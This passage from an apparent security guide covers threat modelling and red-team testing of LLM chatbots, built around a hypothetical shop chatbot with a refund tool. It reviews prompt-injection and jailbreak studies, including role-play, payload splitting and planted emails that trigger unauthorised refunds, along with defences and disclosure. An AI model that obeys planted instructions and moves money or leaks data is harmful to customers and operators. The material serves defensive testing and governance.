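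The review gives a score of 7.4 to sounds that trick an agent's speech recognition into hearing a malicious command, and 6.3 to an insider who alters the model or reads private data. The reviewers scored only the technical harm, because the harm to a business varies between companies.

Moia and colleagues point out that CVSS gives an insider threat the same score whether a company runs the model on its own machines or on a cloud provider's, although using a cloud provider gives more people access and so makes an attack more likely. The base score does not account for how many people could carry out the attack. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US standards agency, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The shop should therefore record separately how many people at its suppliers can reach its data.

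Suppose the team rates the planted refund as a remote attack that is highly complex, needs no privileges, depends on a customer asking a question, and has a small effect on integrity alone. The formula gives 3.1, which is Low. If the team thinks the attack is simple, the score rises to 4.3, which is Medium. Multiplying likelihood by impact rated the same threat High or Medium, so if a team mixes methods in one list, the ranking will partly depend on which method was used for each threat.

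The review shows the same problem on a larger scale. It also applied OWASP's risk rating method, which rated six threats Critical, whereas CVSS rated none Critical. CVSS gave many kinds of jailbreak the same score of 7.6, which doesn't help a team choose between them. OWASP is developing a scoring system specifically for AI agents, called AIVSS, which it describes as a living framework. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to March 2026.

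### Rare failures at large scale

Microsoft now argues that multiplying impact by likelihood does not work for systems at massive scale, because a low likelihood gives false comfort about severe harm. On the ten-point scales in the company's retired guide, an unlikely catastrophe (1 × 10) scores the same as a near-certain nuisance (10 × 1). The STRIDE-AI scale even rates a catastrophic threat as Low, with a score of 5, if it has the lowest likelihood.

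Suppose a service handles a billion interactions a day, and one in a million goes badly wrong:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 failures a day

That is 365,000 failures a year. If each one shows one person's medical details to another, few people would call the risk low. The shop's chatbot answers about 500 questions a day, so at the same rate it would fail about once every 2,000 days, or five and a half years.

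Multiplying the number of interactions by the failure rate and the harm from each failure gives a sensible estimate of total harm. Errors arise when a team writes "1" for anything unlikely and leaves out the number of interactions. Even a correct total can mislead, because a company may survive a thousand small losses but not one large loss equal to their sum.

Microsoft recommends prioritizing threats by impact and using likelihood to decide how to respond. Severe threats get attention first, even if they are rare. Staff may handle rare failures through escalation and review, while frequent ones need automatic controls. Every threat needs a planned response, even if it is unlikely.

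In the shop, showing one customer another's address would be rare but severe, so it goes near the top of the list. The response might be to name an employee who can switch off the lookup tool and contact the customer. Slightly wrong delivery estimates are common but minor and can wait, though the eventual fix should be an automatic check against the courier's records. At the billion-interaction service, staff could hardly investigate 1,000 failures a day one by one, so the response should depend on the number of failures as well as their rate.

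A weakness of the rule is that a team can imagine a severe outcome for almost any threat, and so give almost every threat top priority. The shop needs a written definition of "severe", and it can still reasonably use likelihood to order the threats that meet that definition.

### The STRIDE-AI case study

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their method on the email-reading chatbot mentioned earlier. The chatbot ran on a small model, Llama-3-8b, in a sandbox with no real user data. They assembled 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five groups, and ran each prompt three times because the model's output varies. Two reviewers independently classified the 150 responses and resolved disagreements by consensus.

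In the first round, 80 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then stripped markup from retrieved documents and put tags around the emails in the prompt. In the second round, 15 per cent succeeded.

| Group of attacks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Payload splitting (an instruction spread over several pieces of text) | 90% | 20% |
| Context manipulation | 80% | 15% |
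| Role-play escalation | 85% | 20% |
| Indirect injection through documents | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

Some of these percentages cannot be exact, because each group had 30 interactions, and 85, 75 and 15 per cent of 30 are not whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest 5 per cent would explain all of them, although the paper does not mention rounding.

The sample is also small. If role-play succeeded in 6 of 30 interactions after the changes, the true rate for such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 37 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). Three runs of one prompt tend to resemble each other, so a more cautious calculation counts ten prompts instead of 30 interactions, which widens the range to 6 to 51 per cent. The equivalent range before the changes starts at 54 per cent, just above the top of that range, so the fall from 85 to 20 per cent is probably real for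 attacks like these. The difference between 20 per cent for role-play and 10 per cent for indirect injection could easily be chance, so the study does not show that role-play is harder to stop.

The result may not generalize far, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz name their reliance on one model in one sandbox as a primary limitation. They did not adapt the attacks to the new tags, though a real attacker would. They made both changes together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. They also report no test with harmless questions, so a chatbot that refused every question would have scored perfectly.

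A larger problem is that the paper may overstate what the attacks accomplished. The chatbot said it had given an attacker administrator rights and printed what looked like user records. The paper describes this as executing commands, but it does not describe any tool or user database that would have let the model do so. The model may have made the records up, which would still be a failure, since a chatbot should not write such things, but would not be a breach.

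The researchers gave the threat a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, for a risk score of 20. If the harm was only false text, an impact of 2 might be fairer, for an initial score of 8, or Medium. After the changes, they lowered the likelihood to 2 and the score to 10. But their scale defines likelihood by the resources and tools an attack requires, and adding tags to a prompt changes neither. A lower success rate is a good reason to lower the likelihood, but the scale would have to include success rates.

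### What a sound test needs

Sometimes a team only needs to show that a vulnerability exists, and one successful attack is enough. Comparing two models, or the same chatbot before and after a fix, requires an attack success rate, which is easy to measure incorrectly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates are comparable only if they accurately estimate the same kind of quantity.

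Testers have to define what counts as success before they start. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues and found that some asked for things like tips on using dating apps. Only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly have led to a breach of OpenAI's policy. Models that answered the others looked unsafe even though they were just being helpful.

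A test can overstate an attack's success when an attacking model keeps rewriting a request until it gets an answer, because the rewritten request may have become harmless. To avoid this, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) counts an attack on its monitor as successful only if the monitor misses it and a separate model judges the response harmful as an answer to the original request.

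For the shop, a refund attack should count as successful when the payment provider's test system records a refund that the rules do not allow. The team should record separately how often the model requested such a refund and how often the code let it through. If the chatbot only announces a refund, it has misled someone, and the team should record that as a different kind of failure. The STRIDE-AI case study would have been much more informative if it had separated these results.

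Whoever judges the responses will make some errors. If *a* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = *a* × (share of successes the judge recognises) + (1 − *a*) × (share of failures the judge mistakes for successes)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50 per cent of the time on each of two systems, and a judge labels 80 per cent of the results correctly on each. On the first system, the judge correctly labels 76 per cent of successful attacks but counts 16 per cent of failed ones as successes. On the second, those shares are 90 and 30 per cent. The measured success rates are therefore 46 and 60 per cent, which makes the second system look more vulnerable although the two are equally vulnerable. A team should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system it compares.

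The number of attempts matters just as much. A jailbreak study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported 89 per cent success for a new method and 31 per cent for a rival, but the new method had 392 chances at each request, while the rival's final score came from a single response. An attack that works on 1 per cent of independent attempts has a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave an older Llama model plain requests, without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a setting that made its output very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods tested by Chu and colleagues had reached 88 per cent on the same model, though with a different judge. Some elaborate attacks may therefore owe much of their success to repetition.

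The shop should report the success rate for a single attempt and within a fixed number of attempts. The same calculation, applied to the 15 per cent in the STRIDE-AI study, gives an 80 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is the rate the researchers started with. The real figure would be lower, because 15 per cent is an average over prompts that work often and prompts that hardly ever work.

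Every reported rate also needs a range. When no attempt in a test succeeds, the upper end of a 95 per cent range is about 3 divided by the number of independent attempts. If none of 300 attempts on the refund tool succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. To show with attempts like these that the system fails less than once in a million interactions, the shop would need about three million without a failure. It can't run that many, so for rare and severe failures it has to rely on limits in code, which it can check by reading and testing the code.

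Testers should also adapt their attacks to the chatbot's refusals. To tell whether adapting helps, they should allow the same number of attempts for adapted and repeated attacks, because in the tests on Gemini, several rounds of adaptation worked no better than repeating the first round.

The same test should include harmless messages, some of which a filter could mistake for attacks. The shop could use an angry complaint, an email quoting a scam the customer received, and a question about how refunds are approved. If a new filter blocks these, the shop will lose sales or create work for its staff.

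Finally, the shop should rerun the test after every change to the model, system prompt, tools or retrieval software. It should reuse some of the same attacks so that it can compare results, and add some new ones because developers tend to fix the particular examples they have seen.

### A test of layered defences

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tests a three-layer defence on a customer-support chatbot with 500 documents. The first layer screens the user's message with a list of known attack patterns and a trained classifier. The second scans retrieved passages, labels each part of the context with its source and tells the model which sources may give instructions. The third checks the response for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's normal manner.

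The researchers tried every combination of layers on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Layers in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input screening | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Source labels and scanning | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output checks | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input screening and source labels | 31.5% | 5.8% |
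| Input screening and output checks | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Source labels and output checks | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

This test improves on the STRIDE-AI case study by using three models, including harmless questions and showing what each layer contributes. The full defence also did better than NeMo Guardrails, an open-source product, which let 35.1 per cent of attacks through and blocked 8.4 per cent of harmless questions. The three layers added about 61 milliseconds to a response, which a customer would not notice.

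Most of the paper's 5,080 samples were used to train the classifier. The final test used only 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions, so the evidence is weaker than the total suggests. With that many attacks, the uncertainty range for a rate of 11.3 per cent is roughly 8 to 16 per cent. Many attacks were paraphrases of one another, and the researchers do not say whether they kept paraphrases of training examples out of the test. If they did not, the classifier was trained on close variants of some test attacks. The paper's listed sources add up to 2,240 attacks, 600 fewer than the total it gives.

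Ahmed and colleagues claim that the combined effect of the layers exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Their own figures contradict this. Used alone, the layers reduce attack success by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, which adds up to 79.6, while all three together reduce it by 60.1. A weaker claim does hold. If each layer let through the same share of attacks in combination as it did alone, the success rate would be

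71.4% × (44.2 ÷ 71.4) × (51.8 ÷ 71.4) × (38.6 ÷ 71.4) ≈ 17.3%

The measured 11.3 per cent is lower, so the layers seem to complement each other.

The figures for harmless questions are also puzzling, because the full defence blocked fewer of them than input screening alone. The screening layer receives the same message in both cases, so it should still block the same questions when other layers are added, unless the researchers changed its settings. They attribute the drop to the second layer leaving fewer injections for the third to examine, but harmless questions contain no injections.

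The judging method probably matters more. For leaks, the output layer blocks any response whose similarity to the system prompt reaches 0.85, and the judge counts a leak only at the same threshold. For harmful content, the defence and the judge both use the model Llama Guard 2. The judge will therefore usually miss the same responses that the filter misses, and the test will record those attacks as failures. This may partly explain why leaks had the lowest remaining success rate. A human annotator agreed closely with the automatic judges on 100 samples, which is some reassurance, but checking for this problem would require a sample drawn mainly from responses that had passed the filter.

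Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their test was limited because the attackers did not know about the defence and each attack was a single message. Of the 32 attacks that got through, they attribute 12 to new wording that the first layer missed, eight to documents that hinted at an instruction without stating it, and five to attacks built up over several turns. The last category seems inconsistent with a test of single messages.

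If the shop receives 500 questions a day from honest customers, a rate of 4.8 per cent would mean about 24 customers a day having a message blocked or altered. The shop might start with source labels and scanning, which disturbed only 1.3 per cent of harmless questions, and test the other layers on its own customers' messages before switching them on. The test chatbot had no tools, so the study could not measure how many undeserved refunds the layers would prevent. The shop would have to test this with its own refund tool, connected to a test account.

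## How findings should shape governance

When a test confirms a threat, someone has to decide what to do about it, pay for the work and answer for the risk that remains after safeguards are in place (the residual risk). In a small company these jobs often fall to whoever found the problem, who may have no authority over the code or the budget.

### One finding from discovery to decision

Suppose a tester at the shop puts a harmless test email in a copy of the support mailbox and connects the refund tool to a test account. In 12 of the 100 conversations that retrieve the email, the model requests a £15 refund that the customer did not ask for. The code allows all 12 because the orders are genuine and each amount is below £20. The tester resets the daily total between conversations because the £100 limit would otherwise stop the seventh refund.

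The finding needs one named owner who can change the part of the system that failed, in this case the lead developer of the refund tool. Assigning it to "the security team" would let each member assume a colleague was dealing with it.

The owner then sets out the options and what each would cost. The figures below assume that the chatbot makes four honest refunds a day, one of them with an outside email in the context, and that each refund handled by staff costs £1.50 in wages.

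| Option | What the shop does | Cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Removes the refund tool | £6 a day | Staff approve a bad refund |
| Limit | Disables the tool while an outside email is in the context | £1.50 a day | A customer's own messages mislead the model |
| Fix | Gives the model only the tracking number and delivery date, and checks the courier's records before paying | Three days of a developer's time | The courier's records are wrong |
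| Accept | Changes nothing | Up to £90 on a day with an attack | The same attack succeeds again |

The £90 is six refunds of £15. On money alone, withdrawing the tool is worthwhile only if attacks reach the daily limit on more than one day in 15 (6 ÷ 90). Disabling it for outside emails is worthwhile if they reach the limit on more than one day in 60. Nobody at the shop knows how often attacks will come, but the limit is cheap enough to adopt anyway, and the shop can keep it until the fix is ready.

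| Entry in the threat model | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | An outside email can trigger a refund that the customer did not request |
| Owner | Lead developer of the refund tool |
| Decision | Limit today, fix within a month |
| Evidence needed to close it | The code rejects every refund call while an outside email is in the context; after the fix, a repeat of the attack test produces no unauthorised refund, and honest refunds still work |
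| Residual risk | Undeserved refunds by other routes, up to £100 a day |
| Accepted by | Finance director, for six months |
| Review sooner if | The model, tools, data sources or refund limits change |

The developer should not be the person who accepts the residual risk, because accepting it saves the developer work. The finance director, whose budget pays for the refunds, is a better choice. A leak of customers' addresses would harm people who have no say in the decision, so the managing director should decide whether to accept that risk, with advice on data protection law. Nobody should be allowed to accept some risks, such as a known fault that keeps showing customers each other's orders.

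NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes draft advice that recommends expressing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that senior managers can compare them with the organisation's other risks. The refund is easy to express this way. For a leaked address, a figure in pounds may cover only the shop's loss, so the record should describe the harm to the customer separately.

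### When an old decision expires

The finance director accepted a risk in a particular system, and the acceptance should lapse when that system changes in a relevant way.

| Change | Why it matters | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the same one | It may respond differently to planted text | The attack tests and the harmless messages |
| A new tool, such as sending emails | Text that only one customer could see may now reach thousands | Every decision that assumed the model could only write replies |
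| A new data source, such as product reviews | More people can put text into the context | The data flow diagram, then the injection tests |
| A higher refund limit | Each mistake costs more | The finance director's approval |
| An incident or a newly published attack | An assumption may be wrong | The entries that depend on that assumption |

Correcting a spelling mistake on a help page should not trigger a review, or the team will soon ignore the triggers. Important triggers should not depend on anyone's memory. In a February 2026 account of its AI development process, Microsoft warns that model updates, new tools and changing agent behaviour outpace traditional reviews. The shop's deployment software could compare the current model version, tool list and data sources with those in the threat model, and block a release until the owner has confirmed any difference.

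Even an unchanged chatbot needs a review date, because attackers find new methods. In a June 2026 announcement, NIST describes a theorem by Apostol Vassilev, one of its scientists. Vassilev adapts the reasoning that the logician Kurt Gödel used to show that a system built on a finite number of rules has limits on what it can prove. A model's guardrails are also a finite set of rules, and Vassilev concludes that no such set can withstand every hostile prompt. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating continuously, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

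The theorem establishes that a successful prompt exists, but not how long it would take to find, so the shop cannot use it to choose between monthly and yearly testing. Vassilev also says that any defensive infrastructure built around an AI system is potentially vulnerable to some prompt. That seems too broad to cover a refund limit enforced in code, because the limit never processes the prompt.

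### Why alignment bypass and capability abuse need different owners

In another test, a role-play prompt gets the chatbot to write abuse about a rival shop. This is alignment bypass, so the lead developer of the refund tool has nothing to fix in response. The undeserved refund was capability abuse, and rewriting the chatbot's instructions on tone would not have prevented it.

| | Abuse about a rival (alignment bypass) | Undeserved refund (capability abuse) |
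|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service, who is responsible for what the chatbot writes | Lead developer of the refund tool |
| Remedies | System prompt, output filter, a different model, a report to the supplier | Permissions, limits, checks against records |
| Evidence | A lower success rate without many more refusals of harmless messages | A code test that passes every time |
| Who accepts the rest | Whoever answers for the shop's reputation | Whoever pays for the refunds |

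Microsoft makes a similar division when outsiders report problems in its products. Under its severity rules for AI systems, a prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to do something, such as click a link, the rating is Important. Harmful content gets no severity rating. Microsoft decides only whether it is in scope for investigation, considering how detailed the response is, whether the information is already available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the system. Microsoft does not count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability.

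The shop could borrow these rules but would have to decide whether the planted refund involves user interaction, since it happens when a customer asks an ordinary question. The rules give clicks as their example, and the customer clicks nothing harmful, so Critical is the more cautious reading. That rating describes the type of flaw, and the shop can still consider its £100 daily limit when deciding how quickly to act.

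Microsoft (2024) advised customers to assume that any generative model could be jailbroken, to limit the potential damage, and to adapt their response to the situation. NIST has similarly proposed dividing its work on incidents into two workstreams. One would update its advice on responding to cyberattacks against AI, and the other would cover misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety.

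When responsibility is split between owners, a problem can go unaddressed. If a customer gets the model to skip the photograph request and then receives a refund for an intact cup, the head of customer service may see a payments problem while the developer sees a chatbot that is too easily manipulated. The team should record two linked findings and make one person responsible for closing both. The developer's work should come first because it protects the money.

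### Guidance from NIST, OWASP and Microsoft

The shop can base these procedures on an existing framework. The best-known is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the shop, governing includes deciding who may accept a risk, mapping produces the diagram and list of threats, measuring covers the tests, and managing means choosing and carrying out a response. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the framework is voluntary, and NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024.

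NIST is revising version 1.0. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Whatever the new version contains, the shop should keep wrong answers on its own list, because a customer who loses money over an invented returns period still has grounds for complaint.

NIST's newer security guidance is largely unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST has since renamed the project, because US agencies now use "Super Intelligence" for AI, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page lists three subjects: protecting AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defence that uses AI. NIST reports that participants at a January 2026 workshop raised governance and the profile's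 stability over time.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* should provide more specific help. An overlay adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. NIST plans overlays for language model assistants, single agents, groups of agents and developers. So far it has published only an annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies rather than writing replies.

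The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life. NIST (2026) says the new edition concentrates on attacks against agents and has an index that lets readers refer precisely to each one. A common name could help the shop and its supplier tell whether they are discussing the same problem.

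| NIST document | Status in early December 2026 | Use to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Published, under revision | Assigning responsibilities |
| Generative AI profile | Published in July 2024 | Finding risks and actions specific to generative AI |
| Cyber AI (now SI) Profile | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments | Adding the chatbot to an existing security programme |
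| Control overlays | Outline for predictive AI only | Choosing controls, once the overlay for assistants exists |
| Adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Draft, open for comment until 18 December | Naming attacks consistently |

Companies often have to follow several frameworks at once. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those from NIST and ISO, as well as MITRE ATLAS and the EU AI Act. If a business customer asks how the shop meets an ISO standard, the team can look up excessive agency, find the related control and point to the refund limit. The team can also use the crosswalk to find threats for which the shop has no control. The crosswalk cannot show whether a control works, because a badly written refund check would match the same row as a correct one.

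The OWASP GenAI Security Project has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, a standard for enforcing rules while an agent is running. This may be more useful to developers than another mapping, because a refund check, for example, has to run when the payment is made.

Microsoft's Secure Development Lifecycle, its internal process for building secure software, now has six areas specific to AI: threat modelling, observability, memory protection, agent identity and access, model publishing, and shutdown mechanisms. The company organises the work around research, policy, standards, enablement (tools and training for its teams), cross-disciplinary collaboration, and continuous improvement. It has also published design patterns for outside developers, including one for AI incident response. Much of this depends on having specialist departments, but the shop can manage a smaller version in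 which one employee knows how to switch off the refund tool and has practised doing so.

### Which laws reach the shop

AI laws divide responsibility between companies that train models and companies that use them. The shop rents its model, so it is not subject to most of the new rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models.

The EU AI Act has the most detailed security requirements. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against poisoned data or models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection is not on that list by name but fits the general requirement. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed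 the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A chatbot that tracks parcels and pays small refunds is not a listed use, but it probably would be if the shop let it decide which customers could buy on credit. The Act also requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A shop that builds a chatbot around another company's model and runs it under its own name can be the provider of that system. If the shop serves customers in the EU, it should label the chat window clearly.

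California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) compares it with New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The six signatories of a voluntary White House accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

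| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Timing | Does it reach the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and users of AI in listed uses or regulated products | Security, testing, oversight and records | December 2027 and August 2028 | Only if the chatbot gains a high-risk use |
| EU AI Act, notice to users | Providers of systems that interact with people | Telling people they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | Yes, if it serves EU customers |
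| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | 1 January 2027 | No |
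| White House accord | Its six signatories | Safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary | No |

The state laws also concern much larger harms than those the shop faces. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A planted refund is far below that threshold, even if the chatbot belongs to a frontier developer. The shop may still benefit, because it can read its supplier's published safety framework before signing a contract.

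Older law is more likely to affect an ordinary operator. Data protection law covers the chatbot's logs and any leak of customers' details, and consumer law covers misleading answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but a shop would be unwise to rely on that defence.

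In some industries, supervisors examine how companies use AI, whoever trained the model. A framework from the OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, gives examiners a way to evaluate AI in customer service, lending and payments. It covers accountability, outside suppliers, testing, documentation and internal audit. A bank with a chatbot much like the shop's should therefore expect examiners to ask who is responsible for each risk. KPMG (2026), a consultancy, suggests that regulators and others may also come to use the draft NIST profile, which is voluntary, as a benchmark for diligence.

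### What to publish and whom to tell first

Whoever finds a flaw should first tell the people who can stop the harm. For the planted refund, that is the shop's developer. If a prompt gets past the rented model's safety training, the finder should tell the model's supplier, and if a chatbot plugin accepts a forged conversation history, the finder should tell the plugin's developer. If the flaw has exposed personal data, UK and EU law generally require the shop to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless harm to people is unlikely. The shop should also promptly tell customers at high risk so they can protect themselves.

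The boundaries are less clear when several companies share the system. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as still needing clarification. The shop can settle part of this in its contract by asking for a security contact at the supplier, a time limit for replies and notice of changes to the model.

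NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is an ongoing exchange that helps developers, researchers, governments and civil society learn together. Reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about an event that meets set criteria. The shop can share a near miss with other retailers even when it has no duty to report it.

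When companies publish the flaws they find, other companies can check for the same ones, buyers can compare products, and researchers can find out whether defences work. More publication would also help settle the dispute over why so few prompt injections appear in public records. Publicity, or the prospect of it, puts pressure on suppliers that are slow to respond. When Kaya and colleagues reported that eight chatbot plugins accepted forged histories, several developers did not reply or had not acted.

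The case for restraint in publishing is stronger for jailbreaks than for many software flaws. Anyone who can copy and paste can use a jailbreak written in ordinary language, and it may work on other products too. Vassilev notes in the NIST announcement that attackers who find an unknown weakness in one company's system usually soon exploit it in others that share it. Customers cannot install an update to protect themselves, and a supplier may need months to retrain a model. But publication has sometimes helped defenders. The public DAN prompts of 2023 became easier to block because OpenAI could see them.

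A reasonable report can describe an attack without explaining how to repeat it. It would name the type of attack, the affected versions and safeguards, the conditions, the success rate with the number of attempts, the actual harm and the state of the fix. The finder would send the exact wording to the supplier privately. Once a fix works, publishing more detail does little harm to users of that product, though the finder should first check whether anyone else is still exposed. If no fix arrives, the finder should not stay silent indefinitely. Ninety days is a common deadline for ordinary software, after which the finder can at least tell customers which feature to switch off. If the details could help someone make a biological weapon, they should stay private even after a fix.

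### Should bug bounties cover model behaviour?

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report flaws. In a Microsoft podcast (2024), Andrew Paverd explained that such a programme first needs a very clear definition of a bug. Under terms from December 2024, which may have changed, Microsoft paid for flaws in Copilot only if they were rated Critical or Important and researchers could reproduce them on the latest version. Microsoft's current rules give harmful content no severity rating, so a report of such content, for example abuse about a rival, would earn nothing under such terms, although Microsoft welcomes these reports.

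Excluding model behaviour from a bug bounty keeps the programme manageable. Models can produce an unlimited variety of bad text, people disagree about which examples matter, and a company could spend its whole budget on trivial ones. But excluding all of it would discourage people from looking for the most serious jailbreaks, where the text itself is dangerous. A narrow target avoids much of this difficulty. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got past all ten questions in a biological and chemical safety challenge, which left little room for argument about what counted.

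Model outputs vary, so a finder can send one weak prompt hundreds of times and report the single success. The programme could require a jailbreak to work in at least five of ten fresh attempts. A prompt that works 80 per cent of the time would pass more than 99 per cent of the time, while one that works 1 per cent of the time would almost never pass. For unauthorised actions, such as payments, a single success should be enough, since it proves that the code allowed the action.

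The shop should limit its bounty to results it can check in a test account, such as access to another customer's data or a refund that breaks the rules. It can accept reports of bad language without paying for them and pass serious failures of the rented model to the supplier's bounty.

### Do threat models become paperwork?

Critics can fairly object that keeping these records takes time the team could have spent on repairs. A team may write a threat model to satisfy an auditor, copy the threats from a public list and never open the file again. Scores make it easier to treat the exercise as a formality, because an analyst can lower a risk from 20 to 10 by changing one number. A model update may make the document wrong within weeks, yet managers may still feel reassured because it exists.

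Legal incentives can make the problem worse by encouraging long, vague documents. If regulators treat written guidance as a benchmark, a company benefits from having the right documents even if they don't change the product. A candid entry in a threat model can also embarrass the company later, because it proves that someone knew about a risk and accepted it.

Microsoft accepts much of this criticism. It says that security policy fails when teams treat it as a checklist, and recommends examples of good work, reusable patterns, automation and threat modelling done jointly with engineers. This is sensible, but the company offers no figures showing that its teams have avoided the problem. In its published pattern for AI threat modelling, Microsoft suggests more useful signs of success: teams pair each risk with a clear mitigation instead of only documenting it, and they discover misuse mainly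 through monitoring, not users' complaints. It also acknowledges drawbacks, including more complex software, slower responses and time spent on logs and approvals.

The most direct evidence comes from ordinary security work. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018), in *The Battle for New York*, taught threat modelling to 25 employees of New York City's cyber defence organisation. Thirty days later, 20 were regularly using it in their daily work without prompting. After 120 days, safeguards the participants designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and dealt with three vulnerabilities in public-facing servers. This shows that threat modelling can lead to real changes, but the study had no comparison group, some of the blocked attempts might have failed anyway, and the participants had training and support that a small organisation would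 lack. The study also predates language model applications, for which no comparable field study appears to exist.

The shop can check its own records for evidence by counting how many findings led to a change in code, permissions or limits, how long severe findings stayed open, and how many accepted risks have passed their review date. If 20 findings in a year produced 20 documents and no changes, the critics would be right about this shop. A team could manipulate these counts, for example by splitting one repair into five findings, so someone outside the team should occasionally pick an entry and try the attack it describes.

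A small organization's threat model document needs only the diagram, the severe threats, the decisions with their owners and dates, and links to the tests. The organization can delete threats copied from a public list if they don't apply to any part of its system. Where possible, it should record each safeguard as an automated test, because a failing test can block a release even if nobody has read the document.
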